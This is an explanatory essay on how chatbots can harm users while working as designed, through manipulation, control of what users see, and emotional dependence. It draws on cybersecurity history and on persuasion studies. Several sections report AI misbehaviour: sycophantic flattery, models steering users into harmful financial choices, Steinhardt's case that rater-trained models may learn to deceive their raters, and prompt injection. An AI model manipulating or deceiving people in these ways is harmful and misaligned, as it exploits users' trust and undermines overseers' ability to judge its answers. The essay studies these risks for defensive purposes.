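# Manipulation, information control and emotional dependence: the non-technical vulnerabilities that AI systems create

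## What are the non-technical vulnerabilities of AI systems, and who could use them?

A non-technical vulnerability of an AI system is a way the system can expose people to harm while its software works as intended. It arises from how people interact with the system, and exploiting it doesn't require the break-ins or faulty code that cybersecurity traditionally deals with. People come to trust what a chatbot writes, tell it private things and sometimes grow attached to it, and whoever controls the chatbot can exploit any of this. The main non-technical vulnerabilities are manipulation in conversation, control over the information users see, and emotional dependence.

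In an experiment described in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, people who took shopping advice from conversational AI such as ChatGPT tended to spend more money, even when the products they got were no better. An assistant of this kind works as designed when it gathers the options, ranks them and explains in fluent prose what to buy. The extra spending doesn't require an intruder, a bug or anyone who meant the shoppers harm.

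### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. The model learns to do this by training on very large amounts of writing, but a model with only this training makes a poor assistant. The provider, the company that runs the service, then uses further training, called post-training, to give it a tone, habits and a list of things to refuse. In one common form, people compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, call such methods leverage points for product design. The provider decides whether a chatbot talks formally or casually, and whether it presents itself as a robot or as a friend.

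Changing the system prompt is an easier way to influence what a model says. The system prompt is a written instruction that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user normally does not see. A provider can change it by editing a paragraph of text. If somebody added an instruction to favour one brand of running shoe, the user would see the recommendation but not the instruction behind it.

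Many chatbots also have a memory, which works without changing the model. The service stores notes or past conversations and adds the relevant parts to the model's input when the user returns, so the chatbot can ask, for example, how a job interview went.

Memory matters most for AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used as friends, partners or confidants. Leibo and colleagues contrast companions with tools. A tool may or may not remember its users, and remembering them doesn't make it a companion. A companion has to remember, because its job is to build a history with one particular person, and it usually stores different details than a tool does, such as birthdays and the names of relatives. It also needs a stable character, since some users stop seeing a chatbot as an individual when its personality shifts. In practice the two kinds of product overlap, because a general assistant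 becomes a companion for anyone who confides in it every night.

### Three vulnerabilities and how they feed each other

Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim, or by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. When a chatbot manipulates someone, it does so in conversation, through the arguments it chooses and the emotional pressure behind them.

Information control works earlier, by determining what people see, in what order and in what words. Every search engine does this to some extent, but it shows a ranked list of links, with the paid ones labelled, and users can scroll down. *Advertising in AI models*, a paper in the University of Bath's research portal, describes how conversational AI replaces that list with a single thread of text, arranged according to the priorities of the company in control. Users can't tell from that text which alternatives were left out.

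Emotional dependence means relying on an AI system for emotional needs so heavily that it becomes hard to stop using the system or refuse it. This is a vulnerability as well as a sad situation, because someone who cannot bear to lose an AI companion is likely to struggle to turn down what it suggests.

This concern predates the present scale of AI use. In April 2024, Iason Gabriel and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study of assistants more capable than those of the day. It said that a relationship between a user and an assistant can go wrong when the user's emotional dependence is exploited. It also warned that people may come to rely on an assistant for everyday help when its developer has made no adequate commitment to their needs. In 2025, Leibo and colleagues described a "companionship attack vector". They argue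 that loneliness can make people easier to manipulate, so the promise of relieving it may serve as bait. They acknowledge reported evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, and note that rigorous long-term studies are missing. Their warning therefore rests on how such products work, with little long-term data for or against it.

The vulnerabilities are worse together than apart because each creates conditions that another depends on, starting with reliance. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. This growth in use falls well short of dependence, but it means people give one system more hours of attention and make more decisions through it.

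Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. A survey of this kind cannot establish whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. The institute leans towards trust as a reason for taking up chatbots, and the influence may well run both ways.

Users probably trust AI systems partly because the systems use fluent language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss the ELIZA effect, named after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, in which users read more understanding and empathy into a program than its mechanism justifies. They suggest the term "linguistic pareidolia" for what fluent models add to this effect. Just as people see faces in clouds, they perceive a mind behind coherent and responsive sentences, because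 until recently only people produced them. This may happen even when users know they are talking to a computer.

People tell a listener they trust more about themselves, often without stating it outright. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026) gives two examples. A request for help with an essay on American fiction suggests that the user is a high school student, and a request for a quick weeknight dinner suggests a working parent. Months of such requests could add up to a detailed profile, even if the user has never mentioned a divorce or a debt.

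The profile then makes influence easier to tailor. The Center for Humane Technology's *Advertising is coming to AI* points out that the context that helps a chatbot assist someone also shows how to influence them. This is hard to dispute, since a chatbot needs to know that a user panics about money to give them good financial advice, and the same fact is useful to anyone selling loans. The center, which campaigns on these issues, also claims that the result is manipulation on an unprecedented scale, but that goes beyond this observation. How much more persuasive tailoring makes a message has to be tested by experiment. If the tailored message feels like help, the user has another reason to come back, and reliance grows again. The findings behind this cycle come from different people and different services, so they support each step separately rather than the cycle as a whole.

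### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Some influence is legitimate. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to take out a loan for a car.

- **Persuasion** is changing what someone believes or does by communication, whether fairly or not. In the fair case the chatbot sets out the total cost of two loans and argues for the cheaper one. The man can check the sums and disagree.
- **Deception** is getting someone to believe something false. The chatbot tells him that the loan carries no fee for early repayment, when it does.
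- **Coercion** is forcing a choice by making the alternatives unacceptable. The service threatens to delete his saved documents unless he signs. He understands perfectly well what is going on, and that is no help to him.
- **Manipulation** can leave his options open and his facts correct. Last month he told the chatbot that he was afraid of letting his daughter down. Each time he hesitates, the chatbot brings her up.

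Persuasion, manipulation and deception overlap, since persuasion in the broad sense includes some manipulation, and a manipulator may lie. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) says that persuasion can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people judge and often hides the influencer's aims. Manipulation can also be open, as when a relative makes someone feel guilty to get what they want.

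Philosophers disagree on whether manipulation needs intent. Robert Noggle's 1996 account implies that it does, because it defines manipulating people as trying to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator regards as ideal for them. Kate Manne gives the counterexample of a woman who sends lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. She sends them because they make the relatives feel guilty, but she does not consciously intend this and would deny it. Michael Klenk locates the fault in carelessness, where a manipulator seeks an effect without caring whether the method gives the other person a good reason.

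Whether manipulation requires intent depends largely on what the word is used for. Using it to assign blame requires someone whose aims could have been different. The influencer's state of mind matters less if the word describes what happens to the target, because the guilt affects the relatives in the same way whatever the sender intended.

Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as a system secretly steering what a user believes, feels or decides towards an objective the user does not know about. They allow that the steering may come from training or design as well as from an explicit instruction, so nobody has to intend it. However, a chatbot that flatters because people once preferred flattering answers has no objective in the ordinary sense, only a pattern in its output. A definition based on how the influence works, specifically whether it bypasses the user's judgement, covers both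 this chatbot and one with a planted instruction. Blame can then be assessed separately.

### Who could use the vulnerabilities

The provider has the widest reach because it controls the model's post-training, system prompt, memory and user interface. Its motives can be ordinary commercial ones, such as longer sessions, more subscriptions and higher advertising prices. *Advertising in AI models* raises the possibility that corporate interests will shape conversations through hidden prompts without users knowing.

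People within a provider may also disagree. An owner could order a change that most of the staff would oppose, or a single employee with permission to edit the system prompt could change it without telling anyone. How likely this is depends on internal controls, such as whether a second person must approve edits and whether the company records them.

Advertisers already pay to reach ChatGPT's users. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that ChatGPT's advertising business was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch, and had tens of thousands of advertisers. The system matches advertisements to the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, may also draw on the user's wider history with ChatGPT. OpenAI says that advertisements are always labeled, are kept separate from answers and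 do not influence them, and that advertisers get no access to private conversations. It also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users.

The separation seems to matter a lot, judging by what can happen without it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Of those who used a chatbot that argued for the sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search engine. The experiment shows that the chatbot steered people's choices, but not that they were worse off, since a sponsored book may still be a good one.

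Governments and buyers would act through the provider. A government can pressure a company with licences, contracts, court orders or threats, and could ask it to remove a subject from the model's answers or give only an approved version. A buyer of the company gets the model, the stored memories and the users' attachment, and may have very different plans for them from those of the people who ran the company when users confided in the model.

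An outsider can exploit these vulnerabilities without any influence over the provider, because many companies rent out their models and let customers write a system prompt and offer their own chatbot to the public. The customer doesn't need to be skilled in manipulation either. Smith and colleagues review earlier studies in which models instructed only to be persuasive resorted to flattery, emotional appeals and false authority. They also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with a hidden objective pushed people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use.

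Finally, the model itself can influence users without anyone intending it. Post-training rewards answers that people prefer, and people tend to like agreement. This can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user whatever the merits. Smith and colleagues note that sycophancy can reinforce what users already think and may make them more dependent on the model's advice. This case is the hardest to notice because there is no planted instruction to find and no employee to question.

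### How many people use chatbots, and for what

ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, by the company's own count in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). For the United States there is independent polling. Pew Research Center, in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), surveyed 5,119 adults in February. About half of them (49%) had used a chatbot at some point, up from 33% in 2024, as Guskin and Schreier (2026) reported in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. Pew's chart *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) breaks the uses down as shares of all adults, whether or not they use chatbots:

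| Use of chatbots | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% |
| Medical advice | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% |
| News | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Companionship | 4% |

Age makes a large difference. One in five adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots, according to a second Pew chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The companionship figure counts anyone who has ever used a chatbot for companionship, so it is weak evidence of how many people depend on one.

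News is still a minor use of chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people across the countries it surveys get news from chatbots weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main source of news. Weekly use ranges from 5% among the oldest adults to 17% among the youngest. How people use chatbots for news may matter more than how many do. Of those who get news this way, 42% ask follow-up questions, the most common use, and about a third ask the chatbot to judge whether another news source is reliable.

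## How do they differ from the weaknesses that cybersecurity deals with?

Cybersecurity developed to prevent unauthorised actions. In 1981 the computer scientist Carl Landwehr, considering the move from paper files to computers in armed forces, listed three threats to the information in a system: unauthorised disclosure, unauthorised modification and unauthorised withholding. They correspond to security specialists' triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A thief who copies a chatbot's stored conversations breaches confidentiality, an intruder who alters the model breaches integrity, and an attack that knocks the service offline breaches availability.

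All three threats on Landwehr's list are defined as unauthorised. A provider that edits its own system prompt to favour a sponsor is authorised to change it, so the list does not cover the effect on users. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) describes the same gap for false information on the early web, which could do serious damage even when every computer involved worked properly.

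### Attacks on meaning

In 1994 the defence analyst Martin Libicki divided attacks on computer systems into three kinds. A physical attack hits hardware, for instance by cutting a cable. A syntactic attack exploits the logic of software, as a virus does. A semantic attack leaves both intact and feeds in false information, so that whoever relies on the system makes a bad decision. Libicki was thinking partly of software agents that mislead one another. In *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* (2000), the security specialist Bruce Schneier applied the term to attacks on people and predicted that semantic attacks would become more serious than the other two kinds. Digital signatures are little help against them, because they can confirm who sent a message but not whether it is true.

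Cybenko, Giani and Thompson introduced the term cognitive hacking for an attack through an information system that succeeds only by changing people's perceptions and behaviour. They studied such attacks at Dartmouth College from 2001 to 2003, according to *The history of the semantic hacking project* (Thompson and Guillory, 2025). An autonomous attack, by contrast, runs entirely inside the machines. For example, an attacker who uses a flaw in a web server to download credit card numbers doesn't need the card holders to do anything.

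The main example is Emulex, an American technology company. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, aged 23, faced a loss of almost $100,000 because he had bet that Emulex shares would fall and they had risen. He sent a forged press release to Internet Wire, a service that distributes company announcements. According to the forgery, the chief executive had resigned, regulators were investigating and past profits would have to be restated. Internet Wire published it without checking it, and other news services repeated it. The shares fell from $113 to $43, wiping out more than $2.5 billion of market value, before the exchange halted trading. By the end of the day the price had almost recovered. Jakob made $236,000 on his trades, and the police arrested him.

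### A betting model of false belief

The Dartmouth group also described the damage mathematically, with a model borrowed from the theory of gambling. A gambler splits all his money between the horses in a race. For two horses, his wealth grows in the long run at the rate

W = p₁ log(b₁o₁) + p₂ log(b₂o₂)

where p is each horse's chance of winning, b the share of his money he puts on it, and o the payout per dollar. The best strategy turns out to be simple: bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. This makes a careful gambler predictable, because anyone who can change his beliefs about the chances also changes his bets.

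Suppose two horses each win half the time, and a winning bet returns twice the stake. A gambler who knows this splits his money evenly between them and breaks even. Then somebody persuades him that horse A wins 80% of the time, so he puts 80% of his money on A and 20% on B. Each race multiplies his money by 1.6 if A wins and by 0.4 if B wins. He expects A to win eight races in ten, which would turn $100 into $687. If A wins five, as it typically will, he has about $11 left. That is an average loss of 20% per race, since the square root of 1.6 × 0.4 is 0.8.

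| What he believes about horse A | His bet | Growth he expects per race | Typical real result per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 50% of races | 50/50 | 0% | 0% |
| Wins 60% | 60/40 | +2% | −2% |
| Wins 80% | 80/20 | +21% | −20% |
| Wins 95% | 95/5 | +64% | −56% |

(The plain average over a large crowd of such gamblers stays at $100, because a lucky few win a great deal. Most of them are ruined all the same.)

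Nobody has broken into the gambler's account or tampered with the race. The row for 60% may matter most for chatbots, which people consult again and again. A 2% loss on one race is easy to blame on bad luck, but over fifty races the gambler typically loses nearly two thirds of his money.

Cybenko and colleagues say the attacker first makes the game look worth playing and then influences the bet. In the Emulex case, the two "horses" are a rise and a fall in the share price. The model works for harms where a true probability exists and the victim gets it wrong. It explains little about a lonely user who pays to keep an AI companion, since that user may not be mistaken about any probability.

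### The differences, point by point

Most technical attacks start with access that the attacker should not have, such as an administrator's stolen password. Hidden influence can come from someone who is authorised to change the system. For example, an employee who maintains a chatbot's system prompt could add a sentence favouring the company's own insurance. A buyer can also get this access by contract, as in the Character.AI sale.

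The operator's role also differs. Cybersecurity normally treats a system's operator as its defender, and an AI provider does fill that role when it protects a depressed user's conversations from thieves. The same provider could also use those conversations to choose when to offer a subscription, and access controls can't keep it out of its own system. Security specialists know a smaller version of this problem as the insider threat, and Cybenko and colleagues cite an estimate that insiders cause most security breaches. But those insiders betray their organisation, whereas a provider that steers its users may be following its business plan.

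A breach is also harder to define for minds than for computers. The owner of a computer can specify who may read or change each file. Landwehr held that asking whether a system is secure is meaningless without a precise definition of security, and there is no agreed definition for minds. Vincent Ginis and Sam Klein argued in the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard* in 2026 that human cognition, unlike software, has no intended function. If a chatbot got a smoker to quit by bringing up his children every evening, some people would call this care and others manipulation, and there is no specification that could settle the disagreement.

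Logs expose intruders because intrusions tend to look odd, like a login from an unfamiliar country at three in the morning. A chatbot's logs may hold every word of a manipulative conversation and still show nothing odd. When a bank's assistant recommends the bank's own loan to one customer, the advice might be sound. A bias would show up only across thousands of conversations, which outsiders rarely have. In The Dartmouth's *Cybenko web full of false info* (2002), Cybenko explained that cognitive hacks came to light because their consequences were large enough to "catch attention". The Emulex case came to light this way, but influence that moves each person only a little is much less likely to.

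Attribution is difficult in both fields, but for different reasons. Online attackers hide behind false names, so investigators have to find out who they are. With a chatbot, investigators usually know which company is responsible but not what caused the behavior. If a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan, the cause could be a planted instruction, one employee's edit or plain sycophancy. Ginis and Klein describe how a system tuned for engagement learns what holds people's attention. In such cases there may be no culprit, though the company could still change the system.

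Engineers can patch software and restore damaged files from a backup. A provider can delete a chatbot's hidden instruction just as quickly, but a user whom the chatbot has persuaded to distrust his doctor will still distrust the doctor afterwards. When a fake press release caused Emulex shares to plunge in 2000, the price recovered within hours, but investors who had sold near the bottom still lost money.

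The two kinds of weakness also tend to differ in speed. A computer worm can spread overnight without anyone's help. An AI companion that discourages a user from seeing friends might take months to isolate them, and nothing that happens on a single day would justify an alarm. But one edit to a system prompt reaches every user at once.

In cybersecurity, consent usually determines whether a break-in counts as an attack, so a company that hires testers to break into its network hasn't been attacked. Consent is less clear with a chatbot. Someone who turns on its memory to get better reminders has agreed to let it store information, but probably doesn't know that the service might use what they said about their divorce to time a sales offer, even if a paragraph deep in the terms allows it.

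Victims of a technical attack can go years without knowing about it, but an investigator may eventually show them the copied file or the missing money. A changed belief leaves less evidence. Ginis and Klein point out that people tend to construct a justification afterwards, if they notice the change at all. A man who has cooled towards his brother after months of talking to a chatbot has no record of his earlier opinion to compare with his current one, and he may even be right about the brother. Owners of software also pay to defend it because they can see the damage, while human attention has no owner with a budget for its defence.

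### Where the contrast weakens

Cybersecurity has dealt for decades with social engineering, which means tricking someone into giving up a password or other access. In *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information*, Cybenko, Giani and Thompson distinguish it from cognitive hacking by purpose. A social engineer deceives a user to launch a technical attack afterwards, whereas a cognitive hacker wants the changed behaviour itself.

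This distinction is hard to apply in practice. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering consultancy Arup paid about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were AI-generated fakes. The payment was the goal, so by the Dartmouth test this was cognitive hacking. Most security teams would probably call it social engineering, and one of their ordinary precautions, confirming large payments through a separate channel, applies directly.

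Many attacks exploit both technical and non-technical weaknesses. Cybenko and colleagues describe a worm that arrived by email disguised as a Microsoft security patch, so that people infected their computers while trying to protect them. In September 2001 a hacker broke into Yahoo's news site and edited a Reuters story about a man facing criminal charges to say that he faced the death penalty. This was an unauthorised modification, which is on Landwehr's list, but the harm came from what readers would believe. Prompt injection can combine the two kinds of weakness in chatbots. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, to manipulate the model, and its answer may then mislead the user.

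These vulnerabilities differ most from those that cybersecurity deals with when the influencer already controls the service. Much of ordinary security still works against outsiders, and some of its practices could also be applied to providers.

Another objection is to comparing minds with computers, as K. Melton's essay *Intro to Reality Pentesting* does. The title borrows from penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Melton divides a person into three layers. The "sensory interface" takes in signals, the "NeuroCompiler" interprets them before conscious awareness, and the "Mind Kernel" stores beliefs, memories and identity. Two more layers lie beyond the individual: the "Mesh" of connected people and the "cultural substrate". The NeuroCompiler is Melton's name for what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, our fast and automatic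 thinking. According to Melton, most manipulation acts on this layer because it can trigger behaviour without conscious evaluation.

Schneier (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, called the taxonomy compelling and wrote that he had never heard cognition described this way. Several of his readers were warier. One distrusted comparisons between brains and computers in either direction, another noted that Melton is not a neurologist, and a third worried that testing people for cognitive weaknesses could itself become manipulation. The third worry seems the most serious, because people, unlike software, have to consent to a test. The taxonomy's layers may still help an engineer see where in a person's thinking an urgent message takes effect, but they restate a familiar idea from psychology and are not evidence that minds are built like computers.

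### Extending the security triad

Researchers have tried to extend the old definitions to cover these cases, but they differ on what should be protected. Cybenko and colleagues widened "integrity" to cover the user and the computer together, including whether the information that reaches the user is correct. They excluded ordinary advertising, but admitted that it is hard to distinguish from fraud by misinformation.

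*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) adds trust and autonomy to the cybersecurity triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Trust means checking what an AI system claims to know, and autonomy means preserving human agency in decisions that AI mediates. Most of the framework concerns the model's reasoning. Its seven vulnerabilities include invented citations, false context that builds up over a conversation, and emotional framing that changes a model's recommendation. The paper draws on an experiment with 151 people and on 12,180 trials with AI models, where the effect of defences ranged from a 96% reduction in vulnerability to a 135% increase. A safeguard that helps one model can therefore make another more vulnerable. Only autonomy directly concerns the human's reasoning. A model with none of the seven vulnerabilities could still follow its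 provider's instruction to push a product.

Other definitions start from the person. In *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026) quote a recent one that refers to protecting "cognitive assets" from "all forms of unauthorized influence or access". This repeats Landwehr's key word, "unauthorized", but doesn't settle who authorises influence over a mind. Presumably the person does, but people don't authorise every advertisement or piece of advice that influences them.

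Their own definition avoids the problem. They define cognitive security as the degree to which people rely on truthful and constructive information, rather than other information, when they make judgments and decisions. The word "constructive" is meant to exclude true but misleading statements. This improves on the Dartmouth work, which dealt mainly with misinformation, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which true things to mention. The definition fits emotional dependence less well, because someone may have all the facts right about an AI companion and still be unable to leave it.

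*Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security*, a paper by the Cognitive Security Task Force at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, defines cognitive security as protecting human cognitive processes from "hazardous" rather than "unauthorised" influence. The paper, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026, calls on AI researchers to develop attacks and defences for study and to find ways of measuring effects on people. In *Rethinking Cognitive Security*, the group explains that it also considered framings such as cognitive liberty and mental privacy, but chose security because it best accounts for the dangers of technologies made with malicious intent. However, much of the influence in question, especially sycophancy, involves no malice, so the security framing suits it less well.

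### Will the problem grow as AI improves?

In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2026) expects more capable AI systems to threaten more people's cognitive security, which he defines as their ability to maintain control over their beliefs and actions. In the worst case, he thinks, everyone would be at risk. His evidence includes language models that match humans at political persuasion, reports of delusions after long chatbot conversations, and the Arup fraud. Many of the people affected so far were already vulnerable, such as children, the elderly and people with earlier mental illness, but Steinhardt notes that the Arup employee was a typical finance professional.

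Part of his reasoning comes from an earlier essay, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023). Because post-training rewards what human raters prefer, it can also reward answers that fool them. With more ratings, a model can learn what raters tend to miss. Longer conversations give it more information about one person's beliefs and fears. A system that can act online could even create the evidence a person later finds, for example by answering a forum question from a fake account and then linking to the answer.

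Steinhardt also argues that deception could appear suddenly. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7, giving a good honest answer 6, a successful deception 6.5, and a deception they catch 1. If q is the chance of success, deception has a higher expected score than honesty only when 6.5q + (1 − q) is greater than 6, so q must exceed about 91%. A model that could fool raters 90% of the time would have no incentive to try, but at 92% it would have an incentive to try every time. Steinhardt acknowledges that the real change would be more gradual, because some questions are easier to deceive people about than others.

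Experimental support for this mechanism is disputed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which Steinhardt co-wrote, concluded that training on human approval can make a model better at convincing people when it is wrong. A later review, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, found major bugs in the code, and when the reviewers corrected one of the experiments, the effect did not appear. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial products. The incentive is therefore better supported than any estimate of how strongly normal post-training produces the effect.

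One reader of Steinhardt's 2026 post also objected that people never had full control over their beliefs, since teachers, friends and advertisers have always influenced them, and that awareness and consent would be a better aim. This is a good criticism of the definition, but it does little to weaken the forecast. Another reader knew a man who used ChatGPT for four hours a day until his romantic anxiety passed, and concluded that insecurity is the root of the problem. One anecdote isn't enough to support that conclusion, and a person's need and a product's design could both contribute.

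A third reader expected false information to become less of a threat, as long as people have wide access to AI that can check facts. People's attention and values would remain vulnerable, because fact-checking has no obvious equivalent for them.

The sharpest disagreement was over Steinhardt's proposal to test models on simulated users. The objection was that if a simulation could predict how AI affects people, a company could also use it to learn how to affect them. The reply was that a large provider can already experiment on its real users, so a simulation would mainly help independent evaluators, who have no users of their own.

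## How can a provider influence people by choosing what they see?

A chatbot's answer depends on many choices about what to include, and the provider controls most of them. A provider that wanted to favour gas boilers over heat pumps could do so through at least eight of these choices, none of which would require a false statement.

### The points of control

A provider could start with the training data. Leaving out engineers' magazines and keeping the boiler industry's brochures would give the model more material for one side than for the other. This method is slow and imprecise, because nobody can predict well how particular texts will change a particular answer. Outsiders can also use it by publishing large amounts of text where providers are likely to collect it.

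Post-training gives a provider finer control. If it tells the people who rate answers to prefer those that call boilers "proven" and heat pumps "promising", the model learns this slant and applies it to questions the raters never saw. Outsiders may notice such a slant but be unable to trace its source. For example, CPD Blog's *AI Companions*, an opinion piece from a centre for public diplomacy, claims that American, European and Chinese models give different explanations of why America supports Ukraine. It offers no data, and any such differences could come from the training data, post-training or both.

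The system prompt needs only a sentence, such as an instruction to mention boilers first whenever a user asks about heating.

Many chatbots also search the web and write their answers from the pages they find, so the provider can influence which sources they use. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared the websites that several systems cited in response to 11,000 real search queries. Of the 100 sites that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cited most often when it could search, about 40 were also among the 100 that appeared most often in ordinary Google results (a similarity of 25% on the paper's measure). Social media and forums made up 13.4% of Google's results but only 0.1% of GPT's citations, so a homeowner asking GPT about heat pumps would see almost nothing from other homeowners on Reddit. Preferring edited sources is a reasonable design choice, but it still helps determine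 whose experience reaches the user.

Ranking determines which of these pages the model reads first, or at all. A patient user can still find the twentieth page in a list of links, but if a chatbot reads only the top five, ranking a page twentieth has the same effect as removing it. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that Google manually adjusts its search algorithm more than 3,000 times a year, so one more adjustment would be hard to notice.

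A refusal is easier to spot than an omission. If the chatbot declines to discuss carbon monoxide, the user at least knows that something is missing, but an answer that covers the price and running costs of boilers and skips carbon monoxide gives no sign that anything was left out.

A provider that stores details from users' past conversations can keep its general answer about heating balanced and change it only for people who once mentioned a draughty house and a fear of the cold. It can also leave the answer unchanged and place a labelled boiler advertisement underneath, while the user is thinking about heating.

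| Point of control | Who can change it | How quickly | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider's data staff; people who publish online in bulk | Months, usually with a new model | Gaps or slants, with no clear cause |
| Post-training | Provider's researchers and raters | Days to weeks | A change of tone or opinion between versions |
| System prompt | Employees with editing rights; businesses that rent the model | Minutes | A sudden change for everyone; sometimes the text itself, if it leaks |
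| Search and sources | Provider, or the search company it uses | Hours to days | Missing sites, if the chatbot cites its sources |
| Ranking | The same companies | Minutes to days | Very little without many repeated queries |
| Refusals | Provider's policy staff, sometimes under government pressure | Minutes with a filter, weeks with training | The refusal, but not always the reason |
| Memory and personalisation | Provider; users in part, by deleting memories | Immediately, for one person at a time | Almost nothing from another account |
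| Advertisements | Provider and advertisers | Minutes | The label, if there is one |

An outside auditor has to repeat a question many times to detect a slight bias. Suppose an edit raises the share of answers that recommend one brand of boiler from 20% to 25%. By a standard statistical calculation, the auditor would need about 1,100 answers from before the edit and another 1,100 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. An auditor who becomes suspicious only after the edit can't go back and collect the earlier answers.

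### One answer instead of a list

Google's first page lists nine or ten results, so even a biased page shows the user that alternatives exist. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, GPT with web search cited a median of three sources and merged them into one text.

When an AI summary merges several sources, it is hard to know which one shaped the answer. Wikipedia influenced the wording of the summaries more than its share of the citations would suggest. Social media and forums influenced it less, by up to 22 percentage points, even when the summary cited them. A reader who checks the citations may therefore misjudge where the answer came from. Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier audit of four AI search engines, which found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements.

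AI summaries can also remove some signs of doubt. Tentative words such as "perhaps" were 40% rarer in GPT's answers with web search than without it, and 60% rarer in Google's AI summaries. Expressions of certainty also fell, by about 30% and 50% according to Huang and colleagues' own word counts, although they describe confident language as preserved. The summaries seem to have become flatter overall, losing somewhat more doubt than confidence.

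A provider could make an AI's answers more persuasive by adjusting their tone, without changing the facts. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate claims before and after reading an AI's response, varying how detailed and how confident the response was. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also moved people towards the AI's position, but led fewer of them to switch sides.

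Finally, a chatbot gives each user a different answer, which can depend on the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, stored memories and chance. If two neighbours get different advice about heating, they can't easily tell whether the cause is their houses, chance or a sponsor. According to a study that Huang and colleagues cite, even two features from the same company, Google's AI summaries and its older answer boxes, contradicted each other on 33% of questions about pregnancy and baby care.

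Users could open the sources, but few do. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that when an AI summary appeared, people clicked on ordinary search results about half as often, and clicked on a source within the summary in only 1% of visits. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) cites earlier research that found direct answers make people more satisfied with a search but less likely to explore other results.

### Influence without a lie

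*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that choosing what to reveal can change people's decisions even if they reason perfectly and know that the other side wants to influence them. In the paper's example, a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its result honestly. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, yet convicts 60% of all defendants. The same numbers apply to a shopping assistant that chooses what to reveal about products.

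Suppose a certain running shoe would suit 30 out of 100 users and not the other 70. The users know these proportions but not which group they are in. Each buys only if the shoe is at least 50% likely to suit them, so without advice nobody buys. The assistant can tell the groups apart, and its provider earns the same from every sale.

If the assistant recommends the shoe only to the 30 it suits, it sells 30 pairs. If it recommends the shoe to everyone, the recommendation carries no information, the users' estimate stays at 30% and nobody buys. The provider does best in between. Let q be the share of the 70 unsuited users who also get a recommendation. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a recommendation is right is

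P(suits, given a recommendation) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

Users buy as long as this is at least 0.5. That requires 0.3 + 0.7q to be no more than 0.6, so q can be at most 3/7. The assistant then recommends the shoe to the 30 suited users and to 30 of the others. All 60 buy, and each is correct to think that the chance is 50%. (At exactly 50% they are indifferent, and the model assumes that they buy. A cautious provider could recommend the shoe to 29 unsuited users instead of 30.)

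| The assistant recommends the shoe to | Pairs sold | Users who decide correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 70 |
| Only the 30 it suits | 30 | 100 |
| Those 30 and 30 others | 60 | 70 |
| Everybody | 0 | 70 |

The last column shows that 70 users make the right choice under the provider's best rule, the same number as without any assistant. The provider therefore gets all the benefit of the information.

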